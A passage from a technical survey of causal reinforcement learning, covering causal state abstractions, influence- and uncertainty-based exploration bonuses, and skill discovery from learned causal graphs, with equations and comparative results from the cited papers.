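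CDL's abstraction can be unsuitable for a task even when the causal graph is perfect. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward for opening a door only when the clock shows 1 pm. The abstraction leaves out the clock, so the agent sees the same action in the same abstract state rewarded at one time and not at another. If every hour is equally common, the best the agent can do, however much experience it has, is predict a reward of 1/24 for opening the door at any hour.

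Wang and colleagues accept this limit because they expect such rewards to be fairly uncommon, and an abstraction that worked for every possible reward could not omit any state variables. Largely the same group takes the limit more seriously in a later paper, *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They point out that a self-driving car cannot affect a traffic light, so CDL would drop the light and the car could not learn to obey it. This is true on an empty road, but if other cars obey the light and can block the agent's car, the light is an ancestor of a controllable variable and CDL keeps it.

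The alternative is to start from the reward. Bisimulation treats two states as equivalent if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. When the state consists of separate variables, the reward's causal ancestors are enough for a bisimulation, as Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. The two rules give different results in the room with the lock:

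| Reward depends on | CDL keeps | The reward's ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Hand, door, lock, power | Hand |
| Door | Hand, door, lock, power | Hand, door, lock, power |
| Door and clock | Hand, door, lock, power | All five |

CDL keeps more variables than the first task needs and omits some that the last task needs. Bisimulation keeps the right variables for all three tasks, but it needs a new abstraction for each one. For example, an agent that has learned only the hand task has no model of the door, so it must learn one before it can start on the door task.

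### One dynamics graph and many reward graphs

The 2024 paper's method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), avoids much of this relearning. It learns one causal graph of the dynamics for all tasks, and a small graph for each task that shows which variables directly affect the reward. It finds these variables with CDL's leave-one-out comparison, using the reward as the quantity to predict. It then follows the shared dynamics graph backward to find the variables that affect the reward indirectly. For the 1 pm task, an agent that already knew the dynamics would need to learn only that the reward depends on the door and the clock.

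CBM may be unable to identify the reward's parents until the agent has seen the reward change, so it updates the abstraction while the agent learns the task. Whenever the abstraction changes, CBM resets the policy and retrains it on stored experience. In the robot tasks, the agent also received small rewards for partial progress, such as moving its hand closer to a block. If the agent were rewarded only for success, the parents would probably be much harder to find early in training.

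CBM also changes the dynamics model. CDL's model is explicit, which means that it computes a prediction directly from the state and action. Explicit networks tend to smooth over sudden changes, such as the moment when a gripper touches a block and the block starts to move. CBM's implicit model instead gives a score g to each candidate next value and predicts the candidate with the highest score. In training, it learns to distinguish the true value s′ⱼ from N random candidates s̃ₙ by minimising

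−log [ exp g(s′ⱼ) / (exp g(s′ⱼ) + Σₙ exp g(s̃ₙ)) ]

To test a link from variable i, CBM also trains a score ψ that cannot use variable i. The difference φ = g − ψ represents what variable i adds, and the estimate of the conditional mutual information is

E[ log ( (N + 1) exp φ(s′ⱼ) / (exp φ(s′ⱼ) + N Σₙ wₙ exp φ(s̃ₙ)) ) ]

The weights wₙ are proportional to exp ψ(s̃ₙ) and sum to one, so candidates that are plausible without variable i count for more. If variable i adds no information, g equals ψ and φ is zero everywhere. The fraction is then (N + 1)/(1 + N), and its logarithm is correctly zero.

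The estimate can fail when the next value is almost certain, as with a block that nobody touches. The random candidates may all be far from the true value, but their weights must still sum to one, so implausible candidates count as if they were plausible. This can make a useless variable seem informative. CBM reduces the problem by penalising large scores and steep slopes, which flattens the peaks. CBM also predicts more slowly than an explicit model. With 8,192 candidates, it took 28 times as long, though its average error was 0.05 against the explicit model's 0.09. With 2,048 candidates, it took eight times as long and its error was 0.06.

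Wang and colleagues (2024) compared both types of model in two simulated robot environments, one with blocks and one with an L-shaped tool. To isolate the effect of the dynamics model, they supplied the true links to the reward. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Share classified correctly | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Links, block environment | 87.5 | 90.5 |
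| Variables to keep, picking up a block | 53.2 | 95.7 |
| Variables to keep, stacking | 59.6 | 95.7 |
| Links, tool environment | 82.6 | 85.5 |
| Variables to keep, tool task | 80.0 | 98.8 |

Improving the graph's accuracy by only three percentage points raised the abstraction's accuracy by 19 to 43 points, in large part because the explicit and implicit models made different kinds of error. The explicit models tended to include false links, each of which could bring in an irrelevant variable and its ancestors. The implicit models tended to miss rarely active links, which did less harm when another path kept the variable in the abstraction.

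CBM learned all five test tasks at least as efficiently as CDL and two other abstraction methods. On picking up a block and on two simulated walking and running tasks, it nearly matched an agent that used the true minimal abstraction. The benefit was largest on hard tasks. In the tool task, the robot had to use the tool to fetch a distant block and then put the block in a container. After 40,000 episodes, an agent that used every variable had learned only to grasp the tool, while CBM learned much faster.

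The test environments put CDL at a particular disadvantage because they contained 20 extra variables that the action controlled but no task needed, and CDL by definition keeps all such variables. The experiments also provide less evidence about reuse than the paper's title suggests, since only picking and stacking used a dynamics model trained in advance. For the other three tasks, CBM learned the dynamics from scratch along with the policy.

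### A separate abstraction for each variable

In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) choose variables separately for each prediction instead of once for the whole state. Their abstraction for variable j treats two states as the same if, for every action, they give the same probabilities for the next value of j. Keeping only the parents of j produces such an abstraction. In the room with the lock, the abstraction for the hand would omit the door, but the agent's model would still use the door to predict other variables.

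They prove that planning with such a model is nearly optimal if the prediction errors are small enough, but the requirement is strict. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect reward model and ideal data, the bound on the lost reward is informative only if the errors of all the variables add up to less than about 0.02. Otherwise, the bound exceeds the largest possible total reward.

For complex environments, Tomar and colleagues train two models on different samples instead of learning a graph, and penalise disagreement between the models about one randomly chosen variable at a time. They reason that the two models will pick up different spurious correlations. On a simulated humanoid, this reduced prediction error most with 200,000 to 500,000 samples, and the benefit disappeared with more data. The effect on control was weaker. The method scored higher in nine of 12 comparisons across four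 simulated robots and three planning horizons, but only two of those gains were more than twice their standard error.

### Variables learned from images

These methods all begin with named variables. An agent that sees only images can instead learn latent variables, which are numbers a network computes to summarise the images. Agents often train the network to reconstruct each image from these numbers, so the numbers have to represent everything visible, including irrelevant background movement. In an experiment in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), irrelevant features took up most of a model's capacity when a simulated cheetah ran in front of a complex background.

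Huang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, keep the latent variables that affect future reward, directly or through other latent variables. This is the rule of keeping the reward's ancestors, applied to variables that the model has to invent. Their model learns masks for the links among latent variables, actions, images and rewards. As well as reconstructing and predicting images, it maximises

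I(kept; R | past) − I(dropped; R | past)

where I is conditional mutual information, R is the total future reward, and "past" stands for the previous kept variables and the last two actions. Further penalties limit the number of kept variables, the number of links and the amount of information taken from each image.

In a car-racing game, this method kept 21 of 32 latent variables. With unrelated videos playing in the background, it scored 954 when the agent also trained on imagined experience and 938 when it did not. Dreamer, a widely used agent that learns from imagined experience, scored 621, and a bisimulation method called DBC scored 803. The advantage over DBC is no larger than its standard error. Huang and colleagues limited every method to 21 latent variables, which may have lowered Dreamer's score.

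Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *Denoised MDPs* that an agent can sometimes ignore even variables that affect the reward. Their example is a person opening a curtain to let in sunlight. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is best in any weather. More generally, suppose the state divides into a part x that the agent can influence and a part y that changes by itself without affecting x, and the reward is the sum rₓ(x) + r_y(y). The agent's actions cannot change the total from r_y, so the best policy depends only on x.

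The sum is essential. The reward for opening the door at 1 pm is a product, because the door earns a point only if the time is right, so the clock has to be part of x. Anything that affects the door, such as the lock, also belongs in x. The model has a third part, z, for things that do not affect the reward or the other two parts, such as a bird that flies off when the curtain opens. Its training loss is

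reconstruction error + α(KLₓ + β KL_y + β KL_z)

Each KL term measures how much new information that part takes from the images. Since β is less than one, the loss penalises information in x more than in y or z, which encourages the model to put information in x only when necessary. Wang and colleagues report better control than earlier methods on simulated robots with several kinds of distractor. In their visual comparisons, the model put camera movements in the noise part, whereas Task Informed Abstractions, the earlier method from 2021, treated them as signal. In a later comparison, however, *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes the method's performance with distractors as moderate and more variable.

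The method also did badly in the CBM experiments, dropping almost every variable in the stacking task. The CBM paper attributes this to an assumption that the parts of the state do not affect one another. That explanation seems only partly right, because the original model lets z depend on everything else, so z could include the irrelevant blocks that the robot can move. The poor result may come from the experiment's adaptation of the method, which replaced the image networks with a mask over given variables.

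*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFactor, which divides the latent variables into four groups by whether the action affects them directly and whether they have a path to the reward. In driving, for example, the car's speed has both properties, the surrounding vehicles only affect the reward, the music only responds to the driver's actions, and distant scenery has neither property. The policy uses the two groups that have a path to the reward. The training objective adds a reward term like that of Huang and colleagues to the usual reconstruction and KL terms, and weights each group's KL term separately.

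Liu and colleagues say that this contradicts the claim that an agent needs only controllable, reward-relevant variables. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "controllable". Liu and colleagues use the word only for variables that the action affects directly, so they count surrounding vehicles as uncontrollable even though those vehicles react to the agent's car. Denoised MDPs would put the same vehicles in x. The methods do differ on some variables, such as the weather in the curtain example, which IFactor keeps and Denoised MDPs can drop.

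IFactor's main advance is a proof that, under certain conditions, a model can recover each of the four groups, though not the individual variables within a group. In experiments, IFactor recovered the true groups in artificial data and outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks with distractors. The split still depends on the reward, so a new task can require a new split. Later work on distractors includes *MInCo* (2025), which addresses conflicting information in models learned from images, and *CausalDreamer* (2026), which addresses separating a model's latent variables.

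## Measuring the agent's influence to guide exploration

A learned causal graph depends on the data it was learned from, and random actions seldom produce informative data. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021), a simulated robot arm moving at random was in a position to affect a block on a table in only 3.3% of time steps. Intrinsic rewards can help by giving the agent a bonus for reaching certain kinds of states, whether or not those states are useful for the current task. Curiosity, a common intrinsic reward, favors outcomes that the agent's model predicted badly. Causal models allow other bonuses, based on what the agent can affect or which causal links are still uncertain.

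### Causal action influence

Seitzer and colleagues define the agent's influence on object j in state s as the mutual information between the action and the object's next state:

Cⱼ(s) = I(s′ⱼ; a | s) = E[ KL( p(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ⱼ | s) ) ]

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the prediction for one action with the average prediction over all actions. The influence is zero only if the action makes no difference to the object in that state. CAIAC, described earlier, uses this measure to determine which objects it can swap.

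Suppose an arm next to a cube has four possible moves, and only the forward move pushes the cube. If all four are equally likely, the cube shifts with probability 1/4. Choosing the forward move raises this probability to 1, a divergence of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each of the other moves lowers it to 0, a divergence of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The influence is the average, (2 + 3 × 0.415)/4 = 0.81 bits. When the arm is on the far side of the table, no move shifts the cube, so the influence is zero.

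The measure depends on the state, not on the action the agent chooses. An arm that moves away from a nearby cube still has influence over it, because a different move would have pushed the cube.

Random motion does not count as influence. The formula takes the uncertainty about the object's next state and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If a shaking table shifts the cube half the time whatever the arm does, both uncertainties are one bit and the influence is zero. If the table is steady but the forward push works only half the time, the influence falls from 0.81 to 0.29 bits.

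To estimate the influence, Seitzer and colleagues train a network that predicts a normal distribution for the object's next position from the state and action. For a given state, they draw K actions at random, usually 32 or 64, and average the divergence of each action's prediction from the mixture of all K predictions. Random sampling can miss rare effects. If only 1% of the possible actions would touch the object, a sample of 64 contains none of them 53% of the time, and the estimate is then close to zero.

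On the block task, the influence measure scored a random state with influence higher than a random state without it 97% of the time. The figure was only 79% for the simulator's record of contacts, because the record omits states in which the arm could have touched the block but did not. For Transformer attention weights it was 46%, no better than guessing. The labels for which states had influence were approximate, because they came from an estimate of how far the arm could move in one step.

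### A bonus, a way to choose actions and a replay priority

Seitzer and colleagues tested three uses of the measure, mainly on a task in which the arm must move the block to a target and the only feedback is whether it succeeded. The comparison agent used hindsight relabelling.

The method adds the agent's influence on the block to the task reward as a bonus. With a well-chosen weight on the bonus, the agent reached 60% success four times as fast as without it. With the bonus but no task reward, the agent learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air.

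The agent can also use the measure to choose exploratory actions instead of picking them at random. It samples several actions and takes the one whose predicted outcome differs most from the average, which in the cube example is the forward push. This roughly doubled sample efficiency.

The single change that helped most was ranking stored episodes by total influence and training more often on the highest-ranked ones. Over three tasks, the agent learned 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast this way as with prioritised experience replay, a standard method that favours transitions where the agent's value estimates were most wrong. In one of these tasks, a rotating table moved the block independently of the arm. Combining two or all three uses made the agent 4 to 10 times as sample-efficient as using none, and with all three it reached 95% success in 3,000 episodes.

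These tasks suit the method because each has a single important object and the designers told the agent which one it was. That information may explain part of the advantage. Ensemble disagreement, a form of curiosity that rewards states where several models make different predictions, came fairly close to the method's performance when limited to the block's position.

The measure also assumes that the agent observes the full state, already divided into objects. It needs an accurate model too, but Seitzer and colleagues found that networks sometimes fail to learn that the action affects the object. *CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem for a four-legged robot that pushes boxes. A hand-written rule predicts that the box moves if the robot is close to it and walking towards it, and a network learns only the corrections for friction, collisions and other effects. The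 bonus can therefore guide the robot before the network has learned much. In simulation, the robot learned faster than with the other methods tested, including in environments with walls, and the policy then worked on a real robot without further training.

### Rewarding doubt about which links are active

Causal action influence measures only an action's effects within one step. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to cook a meatball. An agent that seeks influence will hold the pot with the meatball inside, since it then controls both. Only the stove can heat the meatball, but putting the pot on the stove means giving up that control. A curious agent may instead keep rolling the meatball around the pot because the movement is hard to predict.

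Hu and colleagues' method, ELDEN, instead rewards uncertainty about whether objects affect each other. It trains five dynamics models and extracts a local graph from each, using the derivatives described earlier. If a fraction p of the graphs contain a link, the variance for that link is p(1 − p), which is zero when all the graphs agree and 0.24 when they split three to two. The bonus is the average variance over all possible links. Once all five graphs contain the link from the pot to the meatball, that link adds nothing to the bonus, even if the models still cannot predict how the meatball rolls.

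ELDEN was tested on thawing a fish, washing a car, collecting a gem in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and cooking in a robot kitchen. The agent received a task reward only for finishing. Only ELDEN ever completed the last three tasks. Agents using curiosity, ensemble disagreement, an influence bonus or no bonus never did. Curiosity learned faster than ELDEN on the simpler thawing task. It also learned faster in an empty room where the agent only had to reach a particular square, because that task has no interactions to discover.

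The contrast on the three hard tasks is large, but each method had only three runs, and Hu and colleagues report that one ELDEN run failed to find a good policy. All the agents used ready-made skills such as "go to the stove" and "pick up the pot", which make interactions much more likely. The influence bonus rewarded the agent for affecting as many objects as possible, whereas Seitzer and colleagues' version rewarded it for affecting one chosen object.

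ELDEN solved the kitchen task even though it identified that environment's links poorly. Replacing the derivatives with the leave-one-out ratio also worked. The benefit therefore seems to come more from rewarding uncertainty about links than from how they are detected. However, the agent failed in the kitchen unless the models were trained more often on transitions they predicted badly, because some interactions, such as frying the meatball in butter, were otherwise too rare for the models to learn.

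### Looking for links that the graph lacks

CDL uses exploration to correct its global graph. Its reward for transitions that the dense predictor explains better than the causal one is

r = tanh( τ Σⱼ log [ p̂(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p̂(s′ⱼ | parents of j) ] )

where τ sets the scale and tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. A positive reward usually means that the graph lacks a parent. Suppose the graph has no link from a fixed cube to the robot's hand. When the hand hits the cube and stops, the dense predictor may expect this while the causal one does not, so the agent has a reason to hit the cube again. More collisions also raise the link's average conditional mutual information, which can lift it above CDL's threshold.

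The reward cannot help identify a false link, because both predictors use that input. It also cannot help find an effect that even the dense predictor has not yet learned.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of collecting 1.8 million transitions in their robot-arm environment:

| Data collection | Graph accuracy | True links found | Reported links that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL's reward | 90.2% | 61.2% | 98.0% |
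| Uniform choice of skills | 89.1% | 59.3% | 94.3% |
| Curiosity | 88.9% | 57.3% | 95.6% |

The gain over uniform choice is about six links out of 552. Roughly half of it comes from finding more true links and the rest from avoiding false ones. The difference may be small partly because the uniform policy chose among skills such as grasping and pushing, so it already produced many contacts. The curious agent kept moving the loose cube, whose position is harder to predict while it moves, and so learned less about the cubes that can block the arm.

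### Control through the learned graph

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between action and next state over all ways of choosing actions. For the arm next to the cube, it is one bit, which the arm achieves by pushing half the time. Causal action influence assumes equally likely actions, so it can never exceed one-step empowerment.

Cao and colleagues' method, Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL), calculates empowerment with a causal model and a dense model, and aims to maximise the difference between the two values. It first collects data with CDL's reward and learns a graph. It then alternates between exploring to increase this difference and updating the graph, and finally learns the task.

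The reward that ECL actually uses is not a measure of control. The difference in empowerment splits into the difference between two entropies, which measure how uncertain each model is about the next state before the action is known, and the term

KL( p̂(s′ | s, a; causal) ‖ p̂(s′ | s, a; dense) )

Cao and colleagues drop the entropies for simplicity and maximise only the KL term. This term is large wherever the two models' predictions differ, including for objects the agent cannot affect. While learning a task, ECL adds another bonus, called curiosity. Its formula simplifies to the expected value of log[p̂(dense)/p̂(causal)], which is CDL's reward without the tanh and the scale factor.

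ECL found more of the true links than CDL on the hardest chemical graph. Over four runs, it also earned higher task rewards than CDL, trainable masks and dense models in the chemical and robot-arm environments. But when Cao and colleagues set the weight of the curiosity bonus to zero in the chemical environments, ECL only matched CDL. So most of the improvement in task rewards in those environments seems to come from the bonus during task learning rather than the earlier search for empowerment.

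They also applied ECL to latent variables from IFactor, the method for images described in the previous section. This improved on IFactor alone in a task with a moving video background. On three simulated robot tasks, maximising the difference between the models worked better than maximising the causal model's empowerment alone, though both versions learned well.

### Noise and mastered objects

An exploration bonus can keep an agent watching something random that it can never predict, or using an object that it already understands. The table shows which of these problems each bonus is vulnerable to if its models are reasonably accurate.

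| Bonus | Random noise | A mastered object |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity (prediction error) | Can trap the agent | Safe if its motion is predictable |
| Causal action influence | Safe | Can trap the agent |
| ELDEN | Safe once the models agree on the links | Safe once the models agree on the links |
| CDL's reward | Safe on average | Safe once the graph has its links |
| ECL's exploration reward | Safe if the two models agree | Safe if the two models agree |

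Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that both traps can affect even perfect optimisers. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. A display shows a random colour and a digit that the agent controls with buttons. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but this turns off the display for good. The agent already knows exactly how the display works. Yet every policy that maximises long-run empowerment skips the inspection to keep control of the digit, and every policy that maximises surprise skips it because the display remains unpredictable.

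Causal action influence should fail in the same way. If the machine's three actions are equally likely, the influence on the digit is 0.92 bits each time the display updates, however long the agent has played with it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that bonuses that persist like this can make an agent explore well-understood states too much and bias its final policy. Seitzer and colleagues limited the risk by capping the bonus. In their main exploration experiment, it could add at most 0.4 per step, while reaching the goal was worth 1. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero brought no further improvement.

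Bonuses for uncertainty about the graph normally fade as the agent learns, but they can persist if the data cannot resolve that uncertainty. If the state contains redundant variables, such as an arm's joint angles and its hand position, some of ELDEN's models may predict a cube's movement from the angles and others from the hand position. All of them can predict perfectly while disagreeing about the links, so the agent would keep earning a bonus for pushing the cube. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) has a similar weakness. Its bonus is the total entropy of the model's probabilities for which links exist in the current state, and this entropy stays high for any link whose existence the data cannot determine. The method also tests links by intervening on individual variables, but this could distinguish redundant variables only if the agent can change one without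 changing the other.

ECL can also keep rewarding disagreement because it does not retrain its dynamics network during the exploration stage. In the room with two doors, an agent could earn reward by holding door B at an unfamiliar angle, which makes the dense model mispredict door A. If the graph already has no link between the doors, updating it would not remove the disagreement, and the agent would learn nothing new about the graph.

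Rewarding reductions in uncertainty is safer than rewarding uncertainty itself. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the agent considers finitely many possible worlds and gives each some initial probability, a policy that explores strictly better by their criterion always gains more total information. The result holds only without discounting. Some information-gain rewards still fail in the alarm example, where the number of possible delays is infinite.

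## Finding skills and subgoals from learned dependencies

An agent can also use a causal graph to decide which abilities to practise and in what order. If a nail moves only when a hammer hits it, the agent has to control the hammer before it can control the nail, so moving the hammer is a useful subgoal. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, low-level policies (often called skills) each learn to reach one subgoal, and a high-level policy chooses which skill to use next.

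The order in which an agent learns skills matters most when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Suppose a task has five steps, and an agent acting at random completes each step one time in 20. It will complete all five about once in 3.2 million attempts. If the agent already has skills for the first four steps that each work nine times in ten, and acts randomly only on the fifth, it will succeed about once in 30 attempts, frequently enough to learn from.

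### Learning the graph and the skills together

*Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CDHRL, which alternates between learning a global graph and training skills, since each depends on the other. In a simplified version of Minecraft, for example, an agent needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, but random actions rarely produce one, so random data rarely show this dependency.

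CDHRL works with discrete variables, such as the number of each item the agent is carrying. Each variable has two possible subgoals, to increase it and to decrease it. At first the agent controls only its own actions. It then repeats these steps:

1. Set each variable it controls to a randomly chosen value, and record what happens until that value changes.
2. Update the graph using these data.
3. Find variables that it does not yet control but whose parents it does.
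4. Train policies to increase and decrease each of these variables.
5. Count a variable as controllable if its policies succeed often enough.

The loop stops when step 3 finds no new variables. To learn the graph, CDHRL gives each link a trainable probability. It draws 25 random graphs at a time and raises the probabilities of links that appear in the graphs that predict best. Finally, it keeps the links with a probability above 80%.

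The graph also limits what each policy can choose. The policy for iron ore can use ordinary actions and the subgoals of iron ore's parents, such as getting a stone pickaxe, but not the subgoals of unrelated items. After the loop ends, a top-level policy learns to choose among all the subgoals to earn the task reward.

Peng and colleagues tested CDHRL in 2D-Minecraft, which has 21 item variables and gives a reward only for getting a diamond, and in Eden, a survival game in which the agent must find food and water. CDHRL learned faster and performed better than the other methods in both, even counting the steps it spent training skills in advance. In 2D-Minecraft, three of the other methods had almost no success in the first million steps. The researchers had removed every useless or unreachable subgoal from the list that one of these methods used, so a good list was not enough by itself. However,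 all three were at a disadvantage because they did not train skills in advance.

CDHRL chooses at random among the subgoals it has found. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, criticise this because many subgoals may not help with the final goal. Their method, HRC, ranks subgoals by their expected causal effect on the final goal, which is

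P(goal | do(A = 1), do(B = 0)) − P(goal | do(A = 0), do(B = 0))

Here A is a set of subgoals that the agent achieves in one case but not the other, and B is a set that it leaves unachieved in both. If a pickaxe requires both wood and stone, getting stone has no effect on the pickaxe while wood is in B, but getting both has an effect when both are in A. HRC treats achieving a subgoal as an intervention, assuming that the subgoal then stays achieved. This assumption suits a permanent tool better than wood, which the agent uses up. Khorasani and colleagues prove bounds on the amount of training needed for tree-shaped graphs and some random graphs, and report needing less training than earlier methods on synthetic tasks and in Minecraft.

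### How errors spread to later subgoals

A missing link can do more damage in CDHRL than in an ordinary dynamics model. If the graph has no link into iron ore, the agent never tries to learn to collect it, so it never practises anything that requires iron. It also never gathers data in which it deliberately varies the amount of iron, so the links that lead on from iron stay poorly learned. A method that found each link with 90% probability, independently of the others, would find every link in a chain of ten only 35% of the time.

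CDHRL reduces the damage in two ways. It updates the graph in every round, so later data can restore a missing link if the loop has not already stopped. It can also learn a shortcut that skips a missing step. In 2D-Minecraft, it sometimes linked sticks directly to iron ore and missed the stone pickaxe in between. The agent then still tries to collect iron ore, but its policy has to make the pickaxe using ordinary actions. Peng and colleagues found that removing 10% of the useful variables did little harm, and they attribute this to such shortcuts.

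False links in the graph mostly waste time. If the graph wrongly shows that sticks affect the weather, the agent will train a policy to change the weather, and that policy will fail the success check. If the graph shows a false parent for something the agent can control, the policy passes the check but has useless subgoals to try.

The skills also improve the graph. In 2D-Minecraft, Peng and colleagues learned a more accurate graph from data collected with skills than from data collected with random actions. An early error in the graph therefore affects later data as well as later subgoals.

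### Effects that take time

CDHRL models only causes from the previous time step. If a furnace produces iron four steps after the agent lights it, and the state does not include how long the furnace has been burning, the Markov property fails and the one-step graph can omit the link between lighting the furnace and getting iron.

*DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to delays that vary at random. An earlier method, D3HRL, looked for links at several delays but treated each delay as fixed. DECHRL learns a separate table of links for each possible delay, then estimates the distribution of delays for each effect. It trains its skills with a form of empowerment that accounts for these delays, so the agent seeks states from which it can influence what happens later.

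The number of possible links to search grows with the maximum delay. For 21 variables and one action, there are 462 possible links if the maximum delay is one step and 3,696 if it is eight. Zhao and colleagues tested DECHRL with maximum delays of four and eight steps in modified versions of 2D-Minecraft and MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, and report that it clearly outperformed other methods. A simplified version that represents delays more coarsely still worked in 2D-Minecraft with delays of up to 30 steps. The method assumes that every cause of a given effect has the same delay distribution, and it excludes effects that build up gradually, such as water that boils only after long heating.

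### Skills that produce a chosen interaction

Each skill in CDHRL changes one variable. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a skill by the local graph it produces, such as one in which a wet rag affects a car.

The method builds on DIAYN, a common way of learning skills without a task reward. DIAYN gives the agent a random label and rewards it if a second network can predict the label from the states the agent visits. The agent therefore learns a distinct behaviour for each label. In a house full of objects, however, it can earn this reward just by standing in a different place for each label.

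A SkiLD skill combines a label b with a target graph g. During skill learning, a high-level policy picks a target from the graphs the agent has already produced, and its reward is 1/√C, where C is how often the agent has produced the resulting graph. A graph earns 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. This encourages the agent to practise rare interactions, which may lead to new ones. The low-level policy earns

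1[produced graph = g] × (1 + λ log q(b | s, g))

where q is the second network's probability for the correct label. The first factor is zero unless the agent produces the target graph. With the paper's λ of 0.5, the second is 1 if the network is certain of the label, and about 0.31 if it is guessing among four labels. The policy therefore learns several distinguishable ways to produce each interaction, such as hammering a nail into different places. For a new task, SkiLD keeps the low-level policy fixed and trains a new high-level policy to choose g and b.

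Matching a whole graph proved too difficult. A scene with seven objects has 56 possible links, including those from the action, and so about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible graphs. SkiLD therefore chooses one object and specifies only that object's parents, which leaves 1,792 possible targets. Without this change, the low-level policy rarely learned even to control the agent's own movement.

Wang and colleagues tested SkiLD on ten tasks in three grid worlds and a simulated robot kitchen:

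| Environment | Objects, including the agent | Tasks | Local graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a printer | 3 | Install the printer | Learned |
| Cleaning a car | 7 | Soak the rag, clean the car, clean the rag | Learned |
| Thawing food | 6 | Thaw a fish, an olive or a date | From the simulator |
| Robot kitchen | 4 | Grasp, wash or cut a peach | From the simulator |

SkiLD did best on nine of the ten tasks. The comparison methods were the skill-learning methods DIAYN and CSD, ELDEN's exploration bonus, a method that builds chains of pairwise interactions, and ordinary reinforcement learning. Only SkiLD ever succeeded at cleaning the rag or cutting the peach, though it was far from mastering either.

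As the table's last column shows, SkiLD received the true local graphs in six of the ten tasks because its dynamics models could not identify them well enough. Cleaning the rag, which used learned graphs, is therefore better evidence for them than cutting the peach, which used true ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the skill without each of its parts, using true graphs where the test needed them. Removing the target graph reduced success to zero, and removing the label made performance notably worse, especially on harder tasks.

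### Learning only from what the agent caused

HInt, Chuck and colleagues' relabelling method described earlier, keeps a relabelled episode only if the agent affected the target object. It checks this by arranging the episode's local graphs in time order and looking for a path from an action to the object. For example, if an action moves the gripper at one step and the gripper pushes the block at the next, a path connects the action to the block. HInt then takes the new goal from the block's positions after the path reaches it.

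When a robot pushes blocks, checking whether the block moved would probably work almost as well as a causal test, since blocks do not move by themselves. A causal test can be necessary in air hockey, where the table slopes and the puck slides back towards the agent if nobody hits it. Ordinary relabelling would treat this slide as a success at getting the puck to the agent's end of the table, and so reward the agent for missing it.

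HInt learned at least as efficiently as the other methods in all four groups of environments. It also worked about as well with interactions inferred by NCII, the object-removal test described earlier, as with the simulator's record of contacts. However, inferring interactions takes a lot of computation. These are the computing times in hours:

| Environment | Training steps | Ordinary relabelling | HInt, recorded contacts | HInt, inferred interactions |
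|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spriteworld | 50 million | 23.3 | 22.1 | 62.2 |
| Robot pushing a block | 10 million | 15.3 | 11.5 | 21.2 |
| Air hockey | 10 million | 4.6 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Franka Kitchen | 3 million | 8.5 | 9.3 | 16.7 |

In Spriteworld and air hockey, HInt with inferred interactions took about 2.7 times as long as ordinary relabelling for the same number of steps. At that rate, even HInt's best result, the fourfold gain in efficiency mentioned earlier, would make training only about 1.5 times as fast. The gain is still worthwhile on a real robot, where collecting experience is slow, but less worthwhile in a fast simulator.

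Errors also add up over an episode. If the test falsely detected contact in 1% of steps, independently, 63% of 100-step episodes without contact would contain at least one false detection. HInt therefore requires a minimum number of interactions. Requiring five would reduce the 63% to about 0.3%, though real errors are unlikely to be independent. Longer paths create more opportunities for error, because if the test falsely links the agent to an obstacle that then hits the target, the agent appears responsible for the hit. In most environments with obstacles, Chuck and colleagues used a simpler test, which checks only whether the object that the agent controls most directly interacts with the target.

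### Skills without a causal graph

Some methods use the list of state variables but learn no links between them. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DUSDi, which gives each skill one component per variable. In a car, one component could control the speed, another the steering and a third the headlights. If each has five settings, the agent can combine them into 125 skills. DUSDi maximises

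Σᵢ [ I(sᵢ; zᵢ) − λ I(s₋ᵢ; zᵢ) ]

where zᵢ is the component for variable i and s₋ᵢ is all the other variables. The first term rewards a component for affecting its own variable, and the second penalises it for affecting others.

The penalty can discourage tool use. If a robot can move a block only with a stick, the stick's position may reveal as much about the block's component as the block's position does. With λ = 1, the penalty would then cancel the reward for moving the block. Hu and colleagues therefore keep λ below 1 and set it to 0.1 in all their experiments.

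The researchers tested DUSDi on 13 tasks in four environments. On a simulated walking robot, it did about as well as earlier methods, as they expected, because those tasks mostly involve moving one body. It did much better than most of them where the agent had to control several things at once, such as ten particles that each interact with a different station. In the particle environment, it also worked with images, after a separate network had learned to identify the objects.

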